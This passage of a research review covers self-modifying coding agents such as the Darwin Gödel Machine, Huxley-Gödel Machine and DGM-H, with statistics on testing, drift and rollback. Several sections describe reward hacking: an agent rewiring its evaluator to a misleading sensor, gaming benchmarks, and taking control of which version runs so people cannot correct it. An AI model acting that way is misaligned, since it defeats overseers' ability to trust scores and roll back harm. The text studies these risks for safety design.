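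Wang and colleagues report no experiments. They acknowledge that very flexible models often learn well in practice, so an agent that exceeds the limit loses the guarantee but doesn't necessarily fail. Their proof that an agent will keep adding flexibility until learning fails assumes a utility function that directly rewards flexibility.

Other methods give weaker guarantees when data is reused. Wu and colleagues drew new random samples from the same pool of images for both attempts, which is valid for measuring accuracy on that pool but not on new images. Gao and colleagues require stronger evidence when a case has appeared before. Without this correction, 23% of accepted changes in one combination didn't help, compared with 10% at the setting they used and none at a stricter one. Their guarantee assumes that the correction is large enough, but they don't say how to work out from data how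 large that is.

### Drift that every test allows

Suppose a change to the greenhouse planner lowers its average daily score by 0.01, and the daily difference between the old and new planners' scores has a standard deviation of 0.5. In a 100-day test, the worse planner gets the higher average about 42% of the time. Twenty such changes would lower the average daily score by 0.2.

By the formula above, a 5% test needs about 211,000 cases to detect one of these losses reliably, but only about 530 to detect all twenty combined, because a loss 20 times as large requires 1/400 as many cases. This kind of drift is therefore very hard to detect by comparing each version only with the one before, but the agent can catch it by occasionally comparing its current program with a much older one.

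Some acceptance rules allow small declines in the score by design. Under TRUST's guarantee, a change is bad only if it lowers the score by at least ten percentage points. Five changes that each lowered the score by nine points would lower it by 45 points in total without violating the guarantee, although the method did much better than this in the experiments. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on medical software in which this kind of gradual decline is called "bio-creep".

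Drift can also affect abilities that the test doesn't cover. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) warns that an agent that selects changes by measured performance can overfit the test or lose earlier abilities. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) therefore recommends separate tests for abilities the agent already has.

### One large change or many small ones

A single large change needs far less testing than the small changes it contains would need separately. Suppose 20 edits to the greenhouse program would each raise its score by 0.01, and their effects add up. Testing them together as one replacement takes about 530 cases at the 5% level. Testing them separately, with the 5% error budget shared among them, takes about 314,000 cases for each edit, or over six million in total. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the resources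 needed for verification and evaluation limit how far reliable self-improvement can go.

But testing changes together can hide a bad one among good ones, as can happen in SSA. If a whole-program replacement passes by mistake, the error can affect the predictor, the planner and the updater at once.

Small changes make it easier to find what went wrong. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a system that edits one component of its harness at a time, tests the old and new versions on the same tasks, and stores what it needs to roll back. If a program's score drops after 20 edits and one edit is to blame, the agent can find it with about five comparisons by repeatedly testing the version halfway through the remaining list. This doesn't work if the loss is spread evenly over all 20.

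Designers can use different units of change for different purposes. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) argues that a single update can alter several components, so a safety analysis should track each lasting change separately. Similarly, a greenhouse agent could test 20 edits together but save each one separately.

### Where rollback fails

Rollback restores only the program, so detecting a loss late can leave harm that rollback doesn't undo. If each test case takes a day, the greenhouse agent needs about 17 months to collect the 530 cases required to detect a loss of 0.2 points per day. Wu and colleagues add that restoring a saved version of a learning system may not recover the resources it has used or the opportunities it would have had on a different path.

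The bad version may also leave behind data that later versions learn from. Sengupta (2026) points out in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* that a self-modifying agent produces its own data and evaluator, which violates an assumption behind most guarantees about learning. If a faulty planner kept the greenhouse cold for a month, the predictor will have learned from that month's data, and restoring the planner alone doesn't correct the predictor.

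A damaged evaluator can undo a rollback. Suppose the greenhouse agent changes its evaluator to read the sensor next to the heater. That spot stays warm even when the far beds freeze, so a planner that saves fuel by letting them freeze gets a better score. If the gardener restores the old planner, the agent will soon switch back to the bad one. The gardener has to repair the evaluator first, then retest every change the agent has accepted since the damage.

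For this reason, *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) recommends keeping all safeguards in parts that the agent can't modify. But a fixed evaluator can't improve, and it may stop fitting the agent's tasks. The system in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) can edit its local evaluator, but only when its results differ from those of a separate real-world evaluator. This helps only if the real-world evaluator is sound. Wang and colleagues face the same problem with their Two-Gate rule. Either the rule stays fixed, or every edit to it must preserve the limit on reachable predictors. They don't claim to have a complete solution.

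Finally, a change can make the agent harder to correct. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) builds on the learning results to argue that an agent whose flexibility grows without limit may no longer generalise from a finite number of corrections. People could still tell the greenhouse agent that it was wrong to open the vents on one frosty night, but it might learn nothing about the next frosty night. They can restore the earlier version if they still have it and control which version runs, but they may be unable to if the agent controls that choice.

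## What have coding agents that edit their own code shown?

Coding agents have substantially raised their own benchmark scores by editing the harness around a language model with fixed weights. Some have also become better at finding useful edits. Researchers have tested how much of itself an agent should be able to edit, but there is less evidence on whether small edits work better than complete rewrites.

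A harness is ordinary code, so an agent that gets better at programming may also get better at improving itself. Two earlier systems led up to this idea. The Self-Taught Optimizer (2023) revised the program that generated its solutions based on how good those solutions were. Gödel Agent (2024) was a single system that both solved tasks and modified itself.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

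Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with one simple coding agent that ran on an existing language model. The agent had a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps an *archive* of agents and repeats this cycle:

1. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
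2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software developer.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. DGM tests the child on a few programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, DGM adds it to the archive, whatever its score. Otherwise DGM discards it.

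The chance of picking an agent with score α and n working children is proportional to:

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so DGM is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

A child agent's score affects how often the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) builds on it but doesn't determine whether DGM keeps it. DGM doesn't need rollback, because the parent stays in the archive and can have more children later. Each step edits part of a program but produces a complete new program that exists alongside the old one.

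### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran DGM on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from Python projects, and a solution counts if it passes tests that the agent can't see. Polyglot covers several programming languages, and most of its tasks require code in only one file.

After 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On 50 Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The agents learned to view selected lines and replace short pieces of text, whereas the original tool could only overwrite whole files. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best one.

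The best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents, created at iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only higher scores would have rejected both.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhang and colleagues also tested three altered versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
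| Always picks the best agent as the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, the agent gained only three percentage points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, because one bad change could hold back every later change.

Self-modification mattered less. When the original agent made all the changes, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full DGM, so almost two thirds of the gain didn't require the agents to get better at modifying agents. The other 11 points are evidence that they did get better. Another piece of evidence is that 51.3% of the full DGM's children kept the basic ability to edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every change.

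Random variation could account for part of these differences, but the ten-point advantage on Polyglot is probably real, because three runs of DGM on that benchmark averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. On SWE-bench, the versions didn't have equal resources. One DGM run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000.

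### What the agents could not change

DGM lets an agent edit only its own Python code. The agent cannot change the language model, the tests, the archive, the rule for picking parents, or the procedure that has o1 propose improvements. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent could in principle rewrite the code that trains its language model, but they left this for future work because of the cost.

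A better harness can help more than one model. Zhang and colleagues took the best SWE-bench agent, which DGM had developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran it with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original harness. With o3-mini, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%.

The harness that DGM developed for Polyglot with o3-mini transferred much less well. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence of generality too, but gains of just over one percentage point suggest that many of the changes compensated for o3-mini's weaknesses.

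An unchanging model may eventually limit what a better harness can do. Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argues that this limit is certain, but that an agent can keep finding new kinds of changes before reaching it if it can rewrite its tools, its tests and the way it divides up tasks. He proposes an experiment to test this but hasn't run it. In 401 real development sessions, the amount of code changed fell steadily from one saved version to the next. Programmers' work from before AI tools shows the same decline, so it doesn't show that the model was the limit.

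### Judging an agent by its descendants

DGM favours parents with high scores, but Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's score on programming tasks is often a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. A high-scoring agent can have descendants that never improve, while a weaker agent starts a more successful line.

They call an agent together with all its descendants a *clade*, a term from biology. An agent's *clade metaproductivity* is the expected performance of the best agent its clade will contain when the search ends. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) can't know this in advance, so it estimates it from the tests run so far:

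tests passed by the clade / all tests taken by the clade

Suppose two agents have each taken 20 tests, and the descendants of each have taken another 40:

| | Agent's own tests | Descendants' tests | Agent's own score | Clade's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 of 20 passed | 12 of 40 passed | 60% | 40% |
| Agent B | 8 of 20 passed | 25 of 40 passed | 40% | 55% |

A search that selects agents by their own scores would build on A, while HGM would usually build on B. The clade score of an agent with no descendants yet is the agent's own score, so HGM uses no better information about new agents than DGM does.

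The estimate is an average, but the quantity it is meant to estimate depends on the clade's best agent. HGM reduces this mismatch by testing promising agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average.

HGM also decides separately when to create an agent and when to test one. DGM gives every new child a set of tests, so a child that fails nine tasks in a row can keep using resources. HGM tests an agent on one task at a time and can stop testing a child that keeps failing. It creates another agent only when Nᵅ is at least the current number of agents, where N is the number of tests so far and α is a setting between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and there are ten agents, HGM creates the eleventh only after it has run 100 tests.

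HGM uses *Thompson sampling* to choose which agent to modify. For each clade, it draws a random success rate from the range that is plausible given the test results, then picks the agent whose clade has the highest draw. A clade with few tests has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw even if its average is low. Towards the end of the search, HGM narrows the ranges and concentrates on the clades that have done best. It chooses its final agent by a cautious estimate of each agent's own success rate, so an agent that passed three tests out of three isn't automatically chosen.

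Wang and colleagues compared HGM with DGM and with the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA as having its best agent so far make the next improvement. The measures that DGM and SICA use to pick parents correlated at only 0.27 to 0.44 with the long-term success of an agent's clade. HGM's measure correlated at 0.63 and 0.78 on the two benchmarks.

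The difference in final scores was smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, HGM's best agent reached 56.67%, compared with 50% and 53.33% for the other two systems. On a set of 60 tasks, a lead of 3.33 points would be two tasks. The saving in processor time is clearer, since HGM used 2.38 times less to reach its higher score. SICA ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget, so the comparison doesn't show what it could have achieved with the full budget.

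Wang and colleagues then moved an agent from GPT-5 mini to the larger GPT-5 and tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a different set of tasks. It matched the best officially checked results from agents designed by people. They call this "human-level" performance, but they compared the agent with other coding agents, not with human programmers.

### Does HGM simulate a Gödel machine?

Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knows every agent's true clade metaproductivity could imitate a Gödel machine. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

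- Only the quality of the final agent matters, and the system earns nothing along the way.
- The system can repeat tests, and the expected result doesn't depend on when it runs them or what happened before.
- Searching for proofs costs nothing.
- Every self-modification costs exactly one unit of a fixed budget.

Under these assumptions, a Gödel machine only has to decide whether a new child or its parent is the better starting point for the rest of the search. Clade metaproductivity measures how good a starting point an agent is.

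The assumptions exclude much of what makes the original problem hard, including the single lifetime and the computation needed to search for proofs. An agent running a greenhouse has to keep its plants alive while it improves itself, and it can't repeat last night's frost to compare two planners. The assumptions fit the development of a coding agent much better, because developers can reset the test environment and care mainly about the final agent.

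Even in that setting, the theorem applies to a system that knows the true values. HGM estimates them from a limited number of tests, and the theorem doesn't determine how much this worsens its decisions.

### Making the modification procedure editable

DGM's procedure for proposing improvements refers specifically to coding. The procedure works on coding benchmarks because solving the tasks and improving the agent require similar skills. An agent that got better at writing poetry, for example, wouldn't necessarily get better at editing its own code.

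*Hyperagents* therefore extends DGM to DGM-H, in which the *meta agent* that makes the modifications can edit itself as well as the *task agent*. The meta agent receives the location of the code, earlier test results, the number of iterations left and an instruction to modify any part of the code. It can change its own prompts, tools, memory and control code.

This made no clear difference in coding. In five runs of 80 iterations each, the median score on 50 Polyglot tasks rose from 14.0% to 34.0%. On the full benchmark it rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain of 18.3 points. The original DGM gained 16.5 points but started and finished higher.

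The other experiments used tasks outside ordinary programming. For paper review, the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. For robotics, it had to write a reward function to train a simulated four-legged robot. The training task was walking, and the final test was raising the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on the final tests, where the highest possible score for paper review is 1:

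| System | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with proposal instructions adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| DGM-H, with the first meta agent making every change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| DGM-H without the archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full DGM-H | 0.710 | 0.372 |

DGM-H did much better than the original DGM. It also scored higher than the version researchers had adapted by hand, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The editable procedure therefore replaced the work of adapting DGM to each kind of task.

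The starting agent's score of 0.0 in paper review exaggerates the later gains. The agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, although guessing "accept" or "reject" in that format would have produced some correct answers. Part of the early improvement came from learning the format.

A further experiment tested whether the meta agents had learned anything they could use elsewhere. The researchers took agents from the paper-review and robotics runs and gave them 50 iterations to produce a grader for solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They didn't let the meta agents change during this experiment, so the results reflect what those agents had already learned:

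| Carried over from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent, while agents from the hand-adapted DGM produced no gain on the new task. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that an agent improved how it improves agents, although the initial grader again scored zero because of its output format.

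The meta agents added a record of every version's scores and a memory for their own conclusions. The original meta agent had no code for keeping such notes. In one entry, an agent noted that its accuracy in paper review had dropped from 61% to 52% and that it now accepted 94% of papers. It blamed an earlier change for overcorrecting and planned clearer rejection criteria.

The advantage of starting with a transferred agent shrank when the meta agents could keep changing and had more time. After 200 iterations, runs that started with a transferred agent reached 0.640 and runs that started with the original agent reached 0.610, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Earlier experience clearly helped within 50 iterations but may not have led to a better final grader. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that its results don't show unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

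DGM-H also keeps the language model, task data, evaluator and number of iterations fixed, partly to stop agents from gaming the tests. The main experiments also fix the rule for picking parents, and *Hyperagents* reports only preliminary results with an editable rule. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets part of the evaluation change. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), it develops a reviewer alongside the coding agent, and the reviewer gives feedback before the full Polyglot test.

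### Are small edits better than complete rewrites?

The DGM-H experiments varied which code the agent could edit, but not the size of the edits. To find out which edit size works better, researchers would have to vary only the size.

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, keeps a collection of programs, uses language models to improve them and scores the results automatically. It doesn't normally edit its own code, although one of its results sped up the training of the language model it runs on.

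In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), users mark the blocks of code that the system may change, and the rest of the code stays as it is. Users separately choose how the language model writes its changes. It usually lists replacements, each with the exact text to remove and the text to put in its place. Users can instead ask for the entire block, which Novikov and colleagues suggest when the code is very short or a complete rewrite is more appropriate.

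Complete rewrites and text replacements can both express a change of any size, but they differ in how much the model has to write. To change two lines of a 300-line block with a complete rewrite, the model has to write all 300 lines, and it can introduce mistakes in any of them. With replacements, it writes only a few lines, but it has to copy each piece of text it is replacing exactly as it appears in the existing code.

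Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger language models. Their earlier system, FunSearch, changed a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a file. But AlphaEvolve also used stronger models, gave them more information and could spend hours testing each program, so we can't tell from its better results how much the wider scope contributed.

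*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a similar system in which language models propose edits to programs from an archive. In the set-up that *DrugSAGE* (2026) used for drug-discovery tasks, ShinkaEvolve prompted the models for a small patch 70% of the time and a complete rewrite 30%. The search over edits described earlier also favoured small changes.

The 70:30 mixture is a design choice and doesn't show which kind of edit is better. Counting how often each kind improves on its parent program wouldn't show this either, because patches might succeed more often while a rare successful rewrite leads to a better line of programs that patches then refine. A fair test would compare separate searches that used only patches, only rewrites or both, with the same language model, scope and total cost. Matching the number of proposals wouldn't equalize cost, because a rewrite usually takes more output.

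DGM provides indirect evidence for smaller edits. Its first agent had to overwrite a whole file to change anything in it, and its descendants added a tool for replacing short pieces of text. But the final score reflects many other changes too. Zhang and colleagues also found that different ways of building a more precise editing tool led to very different performance, so making smaller edits possible doesn't guarantee an improvement.

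### What can benchmark scores support?

The scores support the claim that some agents improved on particular tasks with particular language models, but they are less reliable as measures of how much those agents improved. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, the standard error of its score is about 6.5 percentage points on 60 tasks and about 3.5 points on the 200 SWE-bench tasks that DGM uses for its strongest agents.

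Repeatedly testing agents on one benchmark and choosing the best also favours those that were lucky. DGM's gain on Polyglot was 24 points on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only 16.5 on the full benchmark. The 50.0% on SWE-bench comes from tasks that DGM also used to pick parents and find improvements. The best SWE-bench agent's result on Polyglot is stronger evidence of general improvement, because the search that produced it never used Polyglot tasks. It solved 28.9% of them, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. The best Polyglot agent reached 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the original agent.

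Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had filtered it to leave only solvable tasks, but reports in 2026 identified flaws in the benchmark. Flawed tests can reject correct solutions. If they did so in 20 of 200 tasks, an agent that passed 100 tasks would score 50%, although it had solved at least 100 of the 180 sound tasks, or 56%. Comparisons between agents can still be informative if all of them face the same flawed tasks, but they become misleading if the search adapts the agents to the flaws.

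DGM might adapt in this way, because o1 sees a task's hidden tests when it proposes an improvement. The proposal is supposed to be general, and Zhang and colleagues checked the records by hand and found no sign of agents memorising particular tests. Such a check could still miss a change that looks general but mainly helps with badly written tests.

The language model may also have seen the tasks during training, which Zhang and colleagues consider likely for SWE-bench and less likely for Polyglot. This alone can't explain DGM's rise from 20.0% to 50.0%, because the first and last agents used the same model. But a better harness could help the model use solutions it has memorised, which would raise the benchmark score without any improvement in programming ability.

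Reading the edited code can't replace these tests. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* notes that inspecting a change shows how it works but doesn't establish what the agent can do with it. Benchmarks measure only whether the agent solves their tasks. Zhang and colleagues warn that changes selected only for their scores could introduce security flaws or unwanted behaviour, and that repeated self-modification could make the code hard for people to understand. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no harmful behaviour.

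None of these systems requires a proof before accepting a change. DGM keeps any child that runs and can edit code, HGM chooses its final agent by an estimated success rate, and AlphaEvolve relies on scores that its users define. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that DGM uses benchmark evaluation in place of a proof that utility will improve. Unlike the target theorem, a benchmark score does not account for later rewrites, and the low correlations for DGM and SICA show that it poorly predicts how well an agent's descendants will do.
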